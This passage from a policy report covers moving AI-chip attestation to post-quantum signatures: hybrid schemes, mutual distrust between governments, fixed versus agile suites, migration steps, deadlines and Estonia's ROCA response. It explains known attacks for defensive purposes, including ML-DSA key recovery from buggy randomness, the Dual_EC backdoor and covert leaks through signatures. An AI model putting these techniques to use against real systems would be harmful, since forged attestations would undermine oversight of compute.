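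If one of a chip's signature circuits fails permanently, the verifier shouldn't accept the remaining signature alone, because a holder who had broken ECDSA could falsely claim that the ML-DSA circuit had failed. The chip would have to count as unverified until an inspector had examined it, so each extra signature required would lead to some extra inspections.

Other faults produce signatures that verify but leak the private key, and the second scheme helps against these. Bernstein (2026), in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, built working attacks on two such faults. One attack targets a recreation of a bug in the official 2017 software for Dilithium, which became ML-DSA. The signing equation is z = y + cs₁, and the bug gave both coefficients in each neighbouring pair the same value in the secret y, which is generated afresh for each signature. Subtracting one coefficient of z from the other in each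 pair cancels y, so each signature gives 128 linear equations for the 256 unknowns in each secret polynomial. Two signatures therefore give as many equations as unknowns, and Bernstein's program found a working key in one second on a laptop core.

The other bug is modelled on a mistake in Sony's PlayStation 3, which used the same "random" number in every ECDSA signature. Both altered programs work normally with correct ML-DSA software. If a chip had such a bug in its permanent circuits, a second signature from an unaffected scheme might be the only protection against forgery.

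Older schemes have had similar failures. IETF's *PQ Composite Sigs* (2023) gives ROCA and "psychic signatures" as reasons to combine algorithms. ROCA was a flaw in how some security chips, including TPMs, generated RSA keys, and it made the keys much easier to factor. The psychic-signature bug made some versions of Java accept a pair of zeros as a valid ECDSA signature on any message.

### Why the agencies disagree

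The NSA (2024) has confidence in its approved post-quantum algorithms, so it doesn't require hybrids. It argues that hybrids add negotiation, error handling and testing, and that all communicating parties must support the same combination. Users who pair a new scheme with ECDSA also face a second transition when they remove ECDSA. Its strongest argument is that products fail more often through faulty implementation or configuration than through broken algorithms, so the added complexity can make them less secure. It accepts that some users may need hybrids for compatibility or because of which products are available.

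Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recommend hybrids, which pair lattice schemes with established ones, while the mathematics and software of the new schemes mature. Both make an exception for hash-based signatures, which they consider mature enough to use alone. ANSSI set out its position in 2022 and expected to make hybrids optional later, probably after 2030.

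NIST allows hybrid signatures but doesn't require them. Under earlier guidance quoted by Bindel and colleagues, a product can pass federal validation if at least one component of the hybrid is a properly implemented, approved scheme. Validation doesn't count an unapproved component as a security function. NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), treats hybrid signatures separately from hybrid key exchange. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, says the report confirms a validation route for hybrid key exchange. Once ECDSA is deprecated after 2030, a hybrid of ECDSA and ML-DSA would depend on ML-DSA for long-term approval.

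Vendors can make misleading claims when only one component of a composite signature has been validated. Preuß Mattsson argues that the composite standard serves vendors who want to sell products as "quantum-resistant" when only the RSA or ECDSA component has been validated, not the ML-DSA one. A regulator buying attestation chips should ask for test results on both components.

Researchers dispute how common serious ML-DSA bugs will be. Bernstein cites a study of cryptographic libraries that found about 1.2 published vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code added to OpenSSL and 0.45 per 1,000 added to the NSS library. Only about a quarter of the vulnerabilities across the libraries studied were cryptographic. Bernstein estimates that 25% of ML-DSA libraries will first ship with severe vulnerabilities, according to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026). Bernstein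 concludes that attackers will be able to break far fewer hybrid keys than ML-DSA keys, even for years after the first quantum attack.

Valsorda replied that standard test vectors would easily catch all of these bugs. He also said that Bernstein had found only one real severe bug, in code from 2017, and had invented the others to resemble it. Sophie Schmieg, another cryptographer in the discussion, noted that ECDSA has comparable weaknesses and that ML-DSA protects its random values better. Preuß Mattsson agreed with both and said Ericsson wouldn't support the composite standard in any product. Ericsson uses other hybrid signatures of its own design, so the dispute is partly about this particular standard.

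Bernstein's count of broken keys is also a poor guide for AI chips. He counts all keys equally and assumes that quantum attacks will be too expensive for most of them. But a manufacturer's root key would be among an attacker's first targets. Once a quantum computer could break P-384, pairing ML-DSA with ECDSA would add little protection for that key, even if it helped ordinary users.

That exchange was in June, before Anthropic published its lattice results, and the NSA's guidance is older. CIRG had those results in November when it encouraged hybrids "based on different mathematical foundations". Its advice fits attestation well because a manufacturer can specify both the chip and the verifier's software. This removes much of the compatibility problem that worries the NSA. The case for a second signature is weaker when the first is hash-based. BSI and ANSSI accept hash-based signatures alone,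 and Preuß Mattsson would use SLH-DSA alone for long-term roots.

### Governments that distrust each other's algorithms

Rival governments have a further reason to require several signatures. Each may suspect that the other can secretly break the algorithms it recommends. Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA promoted and that NIST standardised in 2006, is a precedent.

Dual_EC used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. From a secret number t, it computed the point tQ and output most of its horizontal coordinate. The horizontal coordinate of tP became the next secret. Finding a number e such that P = eQ should be impractical, but whoever chose the points could have picked e first and computed P from Q. That person could predict the generator's output:

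1. Take one output and try all 65,536 values of the 16 missing bits, which gives a short list of candidates for tQ.
2. Multiply each candidate by e. For the right one, e(tQ) = t(eQ) = tP, which gives the next secret.
3. Use the next output to find out which candidate was right, and compute everything that follows.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST dropped the generator the following year. Nobody has published e, so there is no public mathematical proof that the NSA had it. Others can also take over a backdoor that benefits one government. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced the point Q in its version of Dual_EC,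 which would let whoever chose the new point decrypt traffic.

A generator like this in an attestation chip could expose the chip's ECDSA private key. Anyone who can predict the random number k used in a signature can rearrange the signing equation to d = r⁻¹(sk − z) and compute the key from that one signature. If the chip also used the generator to create its ML-DSA key, both schemes could fail together.

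China already has its own national algorithms, including the elliptic-curve signature SM2 and the hash function SM3. In February 2025, its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals for new algorithms that resist quantum attack, separately from NIST's programme. American officials would have as much reason to question the resulting standards as Chinese officials have to question NIST's.

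Under accept-all, neither government has to win that argument. Suppose the verifier requires one American and one Chinese scheme:

| Secret ability | Who can forge under accept-any | Who can forge under accept-all |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can break the American scheme | The United States | Nobody |
| China can break the Chinese scheme | China | Nobody |
| Each can break its own scheme | Either | Neither, unless they share their attacks |
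| One government can break both | That government | That government |

The United States wants to be sure that China can't forge evidence of compliance, and China wants to be sure that the United States can't forge evidence of a violation. Each only needs to believe that the other can't break both signature schemes, and they don't have to agree on which one is secure.

The two schemes must also differ mathematically. Requiring ECDSA and SM2 would be politically acceptable to both governments, but one quantum computer would break both. A Chinese competition that ended around 2020 gave a top award to Aigis-sig, a module-lattice signature similar to ML-DSA. If an agreement paired Aigis-sig with ML-DSA, a single advance against structured lattices could break both.

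A pair of hash-based signatures, one using an American hash function and the other SM3, might suit both sides better, because hash-based designs have few places to hide a trapdoor. Each scheme should hash the full message with its own function. The approved composites instead hash the message once before either scheme signs it, so a collision in that one function could make both signatures valid for a different message.

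### Distrust of the chip itself

A second signature doesn't help if a hidden circuit reports false measurements, because the chip will sign them correctly with both schemes. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA denied that the chip had a backdoor. No choice of signature schemes would settle that dispute. Settling it would require access to the design, inspection of sample chips, or a separate device that both sides had helped build.

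The manufacturer can also defeat accept-all without altering the chip. Caliptra derives both of its identity keys from one fused secret, so anyone who copied that secret at the factory could sign with both. A government that could compel the manufacturer to issue false certificates could get them for both schemes. The parties could reduce these risks by fusing separate secrets under each side's supervision and requiring each side to certify the chip's keys. They would still have to trust that the chip kept the two secrets apart, because one scheme's code could leak the other's secret if it could read it.

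A dishonest signer can leak secret data through its signatures by choosing "random" numbers that encode a few bits of it, which an accomplice then reads from ordinary-looking attestations. A chip's holder might reasonably worry that this would reveal what the chip was computing, and requiring a second randomised signature scheme adds a second channel for leaks. Making signatures deterministic closes these channels only if someone can check that the chip is following the deterministic procedure, and it leaves ML-DSA more exposed to side-channel attacks.

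## Would one fixed set of algorithms be safer than an agile design?

Second signatures, spare keys and retirement rules all need extra code, which can contain mistakes. Some protocol designers think such additions cause more trouble than ageing algorithms do. They prefer a single cipher suite, or set of algorithms, with no alternatives. For an AI chip, this could mean one hash function and one signature scheme for everything the chip signs.

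### The case against agility

Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on TLS, made this argument in a talk at the US National Academies. In the notes from that talk, ImperialViolet's *Cryptographic Agility* (2016), he calls agility "a huge cost". Each extra algorithm adds code and divides the attention of the people who study and test that code. The number of combinations grows faster than the number of algorithms. A verifier that supported three hash functions, four signature schemes for reports and four for certificates would have 48 combinations to test, instead of the single combination it would have with one of each.

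Old algorithms also remain in software after most people stop using them. By 2016 TLS had accumulated 25 ciphers and modes. Only nine were in active use, but software could still contain the others. Manufacturers kept launching products that relied on algorithms browser makers hoped to drop within the products' lifetimes. According to Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2019), many commercial virtual private network (VPN) providers accidentally encrypted their users' traffic with Blowfish, an outdated cipher, because their software offered a choice of ciphers. Negotiating which algorithm to use also gives attackers another target, as FREAK and Logjam showed.

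Langley still wants protocols to be able to change, but the history of TLS's version number shows how hard that is. A browser sends the newest version it supports, and the server should reply with that version or its own newest, whichever is older. Many servers instead returned an error when they received a version number they didn't recognise. The bug stayed hidden until someone tried to introduce a new version, and browsers needed workarounds for about 15 years. TLS's list of optional extensions worked somewhat better because new extensions appeared much more often than new versions.

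Langley advises designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled", which means putting all the flexibility in one place and exercising it constantly, for example by sending random dummy values that the other side should ignore. For the algorithms themselves, he recommends "one option. Maybe two."

### WireGuard's single suite

WireGuard, a VPN protocol built into Linux, follows this approach closely. It uses one elliptic curve for exchanging keys, one encryption method and one hash function, and users can't select others. Its designer wrote in *WireGuard* (Donenfeld, 2017) that it "intentionally lacks cipher and protocol agility", so every computer that runs it must update if someone finds a hole in its algorithms. In return, the Linux version can fit in fewer than 4,000 lines of code, which makes it easier to audit.

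WireGuard changes algorithms only with a new protocol version. At the start of each connection, both computers hash a text that names the version and the algorithms, and use the result in deriving their keys. If they disagree about either, they get different keys and can't communicate. New software could support an old version alongside the new one, but Donenfeld (2017), in *Cipher Agility*, recommends keeping insecure machines off secure networks instead.

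Robben and Vanhoef's *Security Testing of WireGuard Implementations* provides some evidence that this simplicity works. They tested eight implementations and found only one bug with a clear security impact. An embedded version checked a packet's destination address instead of its source address, so any authorised user could send packets under someone else's address.

The researchers credit the fixed suite in part, along with WireGuard's narrow scope and a handshake that can't produce working keys unless the software has correctly processed the other side's public key. They didn't run comparable tests on a protocol with negotiation, so it is hard to say how much the fixed suite contributed. The handshake's advantage doesn't extend to attestation, because a verifier that fails to check signatures still accepts genuine reports.

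In 2018 James Bottomley, a Linux developer, asked what would happen when WireGuard's algorithms failed. Its developers would have to either cut off everyone who hadn't updated or rush to add support for a second version, probably making mistakes. Bottomley wanted support for two versions from the start, so that developers could test the change before they needed it. Donenfeld (2018) replied in *Re* that the message format already had room for new versions, which could run alongside old ones. That is true, but in an emergency, having room for a new version is much less useful than having one that has already been tested.

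That emergency may now have arrived. On 2 December 2026, the day of the NSA's announcement, Donenfeld (2026) told users in *Post Quantum WireGuard, WireGuard v2, ongoing AI discoveries, and so forth* that he had begun investigating a second version. He gave no release date and said that designing something elegant with current post-quantum schemes was challenging. Until a new version is released, users can add a secret key that both sides have shared in advance, which protects their traffic even if someone breaks the curve.

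Part of the difficulty is that WireGuard's opening message has to fit in one packet of about 1,200 bytes (Hashimoto, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025). A post-quantum design from 2021 met this limit by using a scheme with very large public keys, which greatly increased the memory that servers needed. Lafourcade, Mahmoud and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Worlds, a Formal Story of WireGuard Hybridization*, later found and fixed several weaknesses in that design. A replacement suite also needs years of scrutiny, so it is better to start before the old suite is at risk.

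### What the standards bodies concede

The IETF officially recommends agility but accepts much of Langley's case. In *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696), Housley (2015) warns that "Support for too many algorithms can lead to implementation vulnerabilities", because rarely used code can hide bugs. Housley advises developers to measure which algorithms people use and remove the rest, and adds that in most cases the algorithm stays strong and the attack exploits how a protocol uses it. Swapping the algorithm wouldn't fix such a flaw, but a new protocol version might.

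But Housley also warns against choosing "one true cipher suite". The first Wi-Fi standard had only one encryption technique, WEP, and its designers tied many other details of the protocol to it. When WEP turned out to be weak, replacing it took a very large effort. Even the simpler move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took more than five years from specification to widespread use. Housley therefore recommends a primary and a secondary suite, different enough that one mathematical advance doesn't break both. Developers should exercise both routinely so that the second works when needed.

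In the December 2025 edition of NIST's white paper, Barker and colleagues also concede that mechanisms for replacing algorithms "will, at the same time, increase complexity", and that agility can "increase attack surfaces". They acknowledge that most security analyses look at the selected algorithms "without considering transition mechanisms". A favourable review of an agile chip may therefore not have covered the mechanisms for replacing its algorithms.

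For hardware that nobody can update, Barker and colleagues suggest building in the most conservative variant of each function, chosen to last the device's whole life. The two camps are closer than they sound, because both want very few algorithms and expect to replace them eventually where they can.

### Why a chip is different

WireGuard can use a single suite because its developers can replace the software. A suite in a chip's circuits or boot memory lasts as long as the chip, and Housley notes that changing an algorithm in high-end data-centre equipment may require new circuit boards. WireGuard's record therefore supports fixing the suite for each version, but it provides little evidence on whether to fix one for the life of a chip.

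The incentives to update also differ. WireGuard users who don't update mostly put their own networks at risk, whereas a chip's holder who wants to forge attestations gains from staying on the old version. A verifier can refuse the old version, but that doesn't help with offline licences, which the chip checks itself.

Some of Langley's objections are weaker for attestation. A verifier with a register of chips doesn't need to negotiate algorithms, and a handful of verifiers can drop an old algorithm more easily than millions of websites. The objection about extra code matters most for boot memory, because the manufacturer can correct firmware but not boot memory.

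Langley also opposes national ciphers, which he thinks have only drawbacks. Requiring a scheme from each side does have a benefit when governments suspect each other's algorithms, but the drawbacks remain. Housley warns that national algorithms can force a company to make several incompatible versions of a product.

### A comparison with illustrative numbers

Suppose a suite has a 1% chance of breaking each year. Its chance of surviving seven years is 0.99⁷, or 93.2%, so a chip with a fixed suite has about a 6.8% chance of being left with a broken one. A chip with an agile design might switch to another suite in time, but its extra code might contain a flaw that lets someone forge attestations.

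Let b be the chance that the suite breaks, r the chance that a replacement then succeeds in time, and f the added chance of a serious flaw in the agile design. Ignoring the small chance that both things go wrong:

- risk of the fixed design = b
- risk of the agile design = b(1 − r) + f

The agile design is safer if f is less than br. With b = 6.8% and r = 80%, the limit for f is about 5.4%. The table starts with these values and f = 2%, then changes one input at a time. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for AI chips.

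| Change from the starting case | Fixed design | Agile design | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 3.4% | Agile |
| Chip stays in service for 15 years | 14.0% | 4.8% | Agile |
| Suite has a 5% yearly chance of breaking | 30.2% | 8.0% | Agile |
| Suite has a 0.2% yearly chance of breaking | 1.4% | 2.3% | Fixed |
| Added chance of a flaw is 6% | 6.8% | 7.4% | Fixed |
| Replacement succeeds only 25% of the time | 6.8% | 7.1% | Fixed |

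The yearly chance of a break is the hardest input to estimate. Bob Blakley, a security executive at Citigroup, described deployed cryptographic systems as "almost always ultimately doomed to fail", according to the National Academies' *Context*. That makes a zero chance implausible but doesn't provide an estimate. The chance is probably lowest for hash-based signatures, so the case for a fixed algorithm is strongest for a hash-based firmware check and much weaker for attestation with ML-DSA.

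Whether a broken algorithm can be replaced successfully depends heavily on having warning before it fails. Housley says algorithms rarely fail without warning, as do Barker and colleagues, but both wrote this before the undisclosed discoveries of December 2026.

The table also treats a break and a flaw as equally harmful, which favours the agile design. A break would come, on average, about halfway through the seven years, so about 3.5 years of trustworthy evidence would be lost. A flaw in boot memory would be present from the first day, so all seven years could be lost. If the aim is to minimise lost years, the limit for f falls from 5.4% to 2.7%. But if the flaw is in firmware and the manufacturer finds and fixes it after one year, the limit rises to about 19%, so the location of the extra code can matter more than the amount.

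### One suite at a time

A middle position is to give each chip one active suite and a tested successor, and to allow changes in one direction only. The active suite can include two signatures, provided that verifiers always require both. The process could work like this:

1. The manufacturer ships chips that attest with suite A. Their firmware also contains suite B, which rests on different mathematics, and verifiers have already registered each chip's suite B key.
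2. Once a month, each chip signs a test message with suite B. Verifiers check the signature but don't accept it as an attestation.
3. When the parties decide to leave suite A, the firmware switches the chip to suite B, deletes the old attestation key and burns a fuse that prevents a return.
4. Verifiers update the chip's entry in their register and never accept suite A from it again.
5. Engineers start work on suite C.

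The monthly test exercises both Langley's "joint" and Housley's secondary suite. Different chips can use different suites during the change, but verifiers accept only one suite from each chip at a time.

*Adding message type 5/6 for PQC* (Spooren, 2026) proposed a similar rule for WireGuard, but the project hasn't adopted it. Once a user configured a post-quantum key for another computer, the software would silently ignore old-style connection requests from that computer. Machines with and without post-quantum keys could share a network, but an attacker couldn't force two upgraded machines back to the old method.

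The proposal also shows why a successor needs review before anyone depends on it. It derives the new long-term private key from the old one, so an attacker who broke the old curve could compute the old private key from its public key and then derive the new one. Caliptra's way of deriving keys avoids this mistake.

One-way replacement makes a mistaken switch hard to recover from. If suite B failed soon after the change, the chip couldn't go back to suite A, and suite C might not be ready. Operators should therefore require stronger evidence before burning the fuse than before suspending an algorithm at the verifier. They also need to limit who can order the switch, because anyone who can order it has power over the chip.

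The support for this position comes mostly from expert judgement and related systems. One precedent is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, which uses signed records to make internet routing more secure. All its users need to support the same signature algorithm, so its transition plan introduces a new algorithm well before phasing out the old one. There seems to be no comparison of one-suite and agile versions of the same product, and no trial of one-way replacement on chips whose holders resist it. WireGuard hasn't yet replaced its suite, so its second version will be the first test of its approach.

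## How are chips already in use moved to new algorithms?

An AI chip's manufacturer has to change the algorithms in hardware that other people hold, and do it before anyone can forge the old signatures. As an example, take a fleet of 100,000 chips that attest with ECDSA P-384 and could run ML-DSA-87 after a firmware update. The move has seven steps:

1. List every key and algorithm that the chips and verifiers rely on.
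2. Install code for the new scheme, first at the verifiers and then on the chips.
3. Have each chip create an ML-DSA key pair.
4. Endorse each new key while ECDSA is still sound.
5. Run both schemes in parallel.
6. Set a date after which verifiers refuse ECDSA.
7. Retire ECDSA in the chips themselves.

### Listing the keys

The NSA's advisory of December 2026 also begins with an inventory (R Street Institute, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*, 2026). Steve Orrin, Intel's federal chief technologist, told Quantum Computing Report that one scan of an ordinary Windows laptop found about 20,000 certificates, keys and algorithms. Only those that the owner relies on for security need to move early. But Orrin added that most inventories miss the firmware beneath the operating system, where a chip's attestation keys and boot checks are.

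US agencies have struggled with this step. A government audit in October found that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices, partly because of gaps in their inventories, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The June 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) may help, because it gives officials until about March 2027 to define a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. Scanning software can't read boot memory, so the manufacturer would have to supply this list for AI chips.

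If the list omits a component that needs ECDSA, that component stops working when someone switches ECDSA off. A forgotten check that still accepts ECDSA is worse, because everything keeps working and nobody notices. Engineers can look for both problems on a test rack by switching ECDSA off to see what fails, then having the manufacturer sign a harmless file with ECDSA alone to see which components accept it.

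The inventory also identifies chips that can't move to new algorithms. In memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House's budget office tells agencies to prioritize such systems for replacement or decommissioning. A regulator can't replace or decommission chips that a foreign company owns, as an agency can with its own equipment.

### New code and new keys

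Verifiers need the new code before the chips do, or they would reject the first chips to upgrade. The update can fail on a chip, or it can succeed but equipment between the chip and the verifier cuts off the longer ML-DSA reports. If only ML-DSA reports time out, that suggests the equipment is cutting them off.

Updating chips in stages limits the damage from a faulty update. A fault that ruined one chip in 1,000 would destroy about 100 in a fleet of 100,000. A trial on 1,000 chips would have a 63% chance of revealing the fault by disabling at least one, and a trial on 3,000 would have a 95% chance.

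The verifier cannot tell a holder who refuses the update from one who is slow to install it, because both holders' chips keep reporting the old firmware version. The verifier can only set a deadline and treat chips that miss it as unverified.

Some standard advice assumes that a system's owner will cooperate. Vought wants agencies to select algorithms in configuration files outside the program, so that administrators can change them without new software. On an exported chip, such a file would let the holder switch back to ECDSA, so the algorithm should be set in signed firmware instead.

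Once the code is installed, each chip creates its new key pair. A bad random number generator can give two chips the same key, which shows up as a duplicate in the verifier's register. It can also give every chip a different but guessable key, and this may go unnoticed for years. A key that someone generated on a computer and then loaded into the chip looks normal too, but that person may have kept a copy.

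Endorsement has to happen while the old signature still means something. The new key can be vouched for by factory records, by the chip's old key or by an inspector, and the old key is the cheapest for a large fleet. The verifier sends a nonce N, and the chip returns its new public key P with two signatures:

- σ₁ = Sign(old key, N ‖ serial number ‖ P)
- σ₂ = Sign(new key, N ‖ serial number ‖ P)

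The first links the public key P to a known chip, and the second shows that the sender holds the matching private key. Without the second, a holder could register one chip's public key under another chip's serial number and later use one chip to answer attestation requests for both.

A forged enrolment is easiest to spot when the genuine chip later tries to enrol under a serial number that already has a new key. The verifier can also compare the number of enrolments with the number of chips sold. Neither check works if the chip's holder made the forgery and keeps the genuine chip switched off.

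### Parallel running and the cut-off

During the parallel period, each chip signs with both schemes. The verifier should require both signatures from a chip as soon as that chip has enrolled, or the accept-any problem will return for the whole period. If only the ML-DSA signature is valid, the old signer is probably faulty. If only the ECDSA signature is valid, the chip may also be faulty, but a forger who had broken ECDSA would send the same kind of report. A cluster of such reports from one holder would justify a visit.

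The period has to be long enough to include rare events such as restarts, repairs and at least one further firmware update. The update is especially important because it changes any new key that the chip derives from its firmware, so the verifier will then receive a key it has no record of.

It is better to fix the cut-off date in advance than to wait for every chip to enrol, because waiting would let any single holder block the cut-off. The serial numbers of chips that haven't moved should also be published. Verifiers can rehearse the cut-off by refusing ECDSA-only reports for an hour, then for a day. Operators who aren't ready will find out from the rejections while it is still easy to help them.

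Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' intermediate certificates that use P-256, according to Garrett. On 4 December 2026, Garrett calculated that the authorities had only until the end of the following week to switch to P-384, because certificates they issued after that would still be valid when Chrome's cut-off arrived. An issuer's practical deadline is therefore the cut-off date minus the lifetime of its certificates. Chrome will keep accepting P-256 in the certificates of individual websites, where one broken key does much less harm.

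Caliptra's identity certificates effectively never expire, so verifiers have to refuse them explicitly.

Retiring the old algorithm comes last because it can't be undone. It involves deleting the chip's old attestation key, raising the rollback counter and burning any fuse that disables ECDSA. If this happens before the chip has produced a valid ML-DSA report, the chip may never be able to attest again. If the fuse didn't burn or the firmware ignores it, the only way to find out is to offer the chip an old firmware version and check that it refuses.

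### The official dates

Five sets of dates bear on signatures. None of them applies directly to an exported chip.

| Source | What it covers | Date for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| CNSA 2.0 | New purchases for US national-security systems | Quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 |
| Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft | Their own systems | Complete in 2029 |
| Executive Order 14412 | High-value and high-impact federal systems, except national-security systems | Post-quantum by 31 December 2031 |
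| Memorandum M-26-15 | The remaining federal systems, with the same exception | 2035 |
| NIST IR 8547 | ECDSA and RSA under NIST's standards | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

The order is number 14412 in the Federal Register, but the White House web page labels it 14409, which is probably why some trade articles use that number. The order sets an earlier deadline, the end of 2030, for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key. News reports that give 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition omit the extra year for signatures.

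NIST tightened its timetable for P-384 between the draft and the final report. A table from the draft, reproduced by NAESB, a North American energy standards body, deprecated only ECDSA keys with 112 bits of security after 2030. Deprecated algorithms are still allowed, but at the user's own risk. Stronger keys, including P-384, would have been fully acceptable until NIST disallowed them after 2035. Mike Gardiner questioned this on NIST's public forum as soon as the draft appeared, in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Gardiner and Bernstein, 2024). He found it odd that an algorithm could be acceptable one month and disallowed a few months later. The final report of October 2026 deprecates ECDSA and RSA at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic.

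CNSA 2.0's purchasing rule could affect chip designs soonest, since it applies to whatever a national-security agency orders starting next month. Orrin points out that the NSA put that start date in an FAQ, not in the main document. In the same FAQ, the NSA gives agencies until the end of 2030 to phase out equipment that can't support the new algorithms, with some exceptions.

The executive order could reach AI chips in two indirect ways. If the Commerce Department ran a verifier for export controls and classed it as a high-impact system, the verifier would have to use post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order also calls for a proposed rule that would make "covered contractors" follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030, though it doesn't define which contractors are covered. M-26-15 is more specific and requires agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms to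 prevent attackers from impersonating devices.

NIST wrote that the federal deadlines "leave little margin", as quoted in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). It estimates that adoption across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes. If that period is counted from the first standards in August 2024, adoption would finish in 2034 at the earliest.

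Signatures are also further behind than encryption. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found in 2026 that products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping while signatures lagged. Encryption is more urgent because attackers can record traffic today and decrypt it later, whereas nobody can use a future quantum computer to pass a live check that has already taken place. Key exchange is also easier to replace, since two computers can adopt a new one by updating their software, while a new signature scheme needs new certificates, new roots and often new hardware. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a post-quantum connection to a chip whose attestation reports still carry ECDSA signatures, so buyers need to ask about the signature separately.

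### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether an organisation is starting too late. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to migrate, and z the years until someone can break the old algorithm. If x + y > z, some of the data will become readable while it must still be secret. With x = 10, y = 5 and z = 12, everything encrypted in the last three years of the migration would become readable before its ten years were up.

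For a live attestation, x is zero because the verifier relies on the answer only when checking it. The condition becomes y < z, so the migration has to finish before the break. This allows more time than the test for secret data, but a late migration can be harder to recover from. An organisation that encrypts its traffic two years late still protects everything it sends from then on. But a verifier that starts enrolling new keys after the break can't tell genuine keys from forged ones, and may never be able to re-establish trust in the fleet remotely.

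The value of y depends on the slowest chips:

y = max(u, s + L)

Here u is the time needed to update and enrol every chip that can switch algorithms, s is the time until the manufacturer ships the last chip that can't, and L is how long that last chip stays in service.

If the last chip with an irreplaceable P-384 anchor ships at the end of 2027 and serves for seven years, then s = 1 and L = 7, counting from the end of 2026. So y is at least 8, and verifiers will need P-384 until the end of 2034. Migrating the other chips in three years rather than five would not change that date. It would be earlier only if shipments ended sooner or the chips were retired sooner.

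That is three years after the executive order's date for signatures, four years after NIST deprecates P-384, and only one year before NIST's 2035 limit. To be out of service by the end of 2031, the last such chip would have had to ship by the end of 2024.

The quantity z is the hardest to know, and forecasts of quantum computers cover only part of it because an ordinary computer might break the algorithm first. If P-384 had a 5% chance of being broken each year, the chance of a break during an eight-year migration would be 34%, compared with 14% during a three-year one. The first break is the one that matters, and it may be secret, so verifiers need a margin on top of y.

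Hardware lead times make s hard to shorten. Orrin says a new feature designed for an Intel processor today would reach the market in about five years, and that Intel has been building LMS and XMSS firmware checks into its chips for five generations. A manufacturer with the same lead time that started from nothing in January 2027 would ship its first post-quantum chips in 2032. If it sold the old design until then, the last of the old chips would be in service until about the end of 2038. Manufacturers that adopt a finished design such as Caliptra can presumably move faster.

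### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity card chips, most of them already issued. About 750,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, contained an Infineon chip that generated weak RSA keys. Estonians use the cards to log in to government services, sign contracts and vote online.

The cause was the ROCA flaw. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found that Infineon's software saved time by choosing only primes of a special form:

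p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

For a 2,048-bit key, M is always the product of the first 126 primes. The chip chose only k and a at random. A method by the cryptographer Don Coppersmith can factor a 2,048-bit number if the attacker knows the remainder when one of its primes is divided by a known number of more than about 512 bits. If that known number is a suitable divisor of M, the special form leaves few enough possible remainders for the attacker to try them all. The researchers estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would take up to about 140 years of processor time, costing between $20,000 and $40,000 to rent in the cloud.

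Since both primes are powers of 65537 modulo M, their product, the public modulus, is too. A program can test for this in about a millisecond without factoring the modulus, so owners could find every weak key in their inventories from the certificates alone.

Infineon learned of the problem in February 2017, but Estonia heard only on 30 August. The rest went quickly:

- On 5 September the government told the public. It also closed the public directory of certificates, so that attackers couldn't easily collect the cards' public keys.
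- In late October it opened a remote update.
- On 3 November it suspended the certificates of all the cards that hadn't been updated, 65 days after the first warning. The update service was overloaded, and for a few days officials gave priority to about 35,000 people, such as doctors, who needed their cards for work.
- On 31 March 2018, after 213 days, the update period ended. Holders had updated about 494,000 cards, or roughly two-thirds. By the government's count that was 94% of the cards people actually used electronically.

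The update moved the cards from RSA to elliptic-curve signatures on P-384, which was possible because the chips already contained working elliptic-curve code that didn't use the faulty prime generator. The cards also shared secret symmetric keys with their issuer, so the issuer could reach a particular card without trusting its RSA key. Because the code and the shared keys were both built in at the factory, the issuer could update the cards' software and avoid a possible mass recall.

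Estonia's seven months is encouraging for a fleet of AI chips, which is smaller and sits in far fewer places. But Estonia had several advantages. Cardholders wanted working cards, and most could do without them for a few days. The flaw was in one company's key generator and not in RSA itself, so the authority that certified the cards could keep signing, whereas a mathematical break of ECDSA could compromise the manufacturer's root key along with the chips' keys. Each Estonian key also cost thousands of dollars to break, so forging all 750,000 identities would have been prohibitively expensive.

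Leaving a third unconverted would also matter more in a governed fleet of chips than it did in Estonia, where most of the unconverted cards were unused. The unconverted chips could include those whose holders have the most to hide.

Another problem with key generation came to light in Estonia in 2018. The card manufacturer had breached its contract by creating the keys for thousands of cards outside the chip, although those cards had been working normally.

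### When the break comes first

If ECDSA is broken before the migration is complete, verifiers' options for each chip depend on how far it had migrated and whether its firmware check is still secure.

| State of the chip at the break | What verifiers can do |
|---|---|
| New key already enrolled | Refuse ECDSA at once; no visit needed |
| No new key, but the firmware check is sound and the chip can run a new scheme | Treat as unverified until an inspector has installed genuine firmware and recorded a new key |
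| No new key, and the chip can sign only with ECDSA | Treat as unverifiable remotely; an inspector can still count it |
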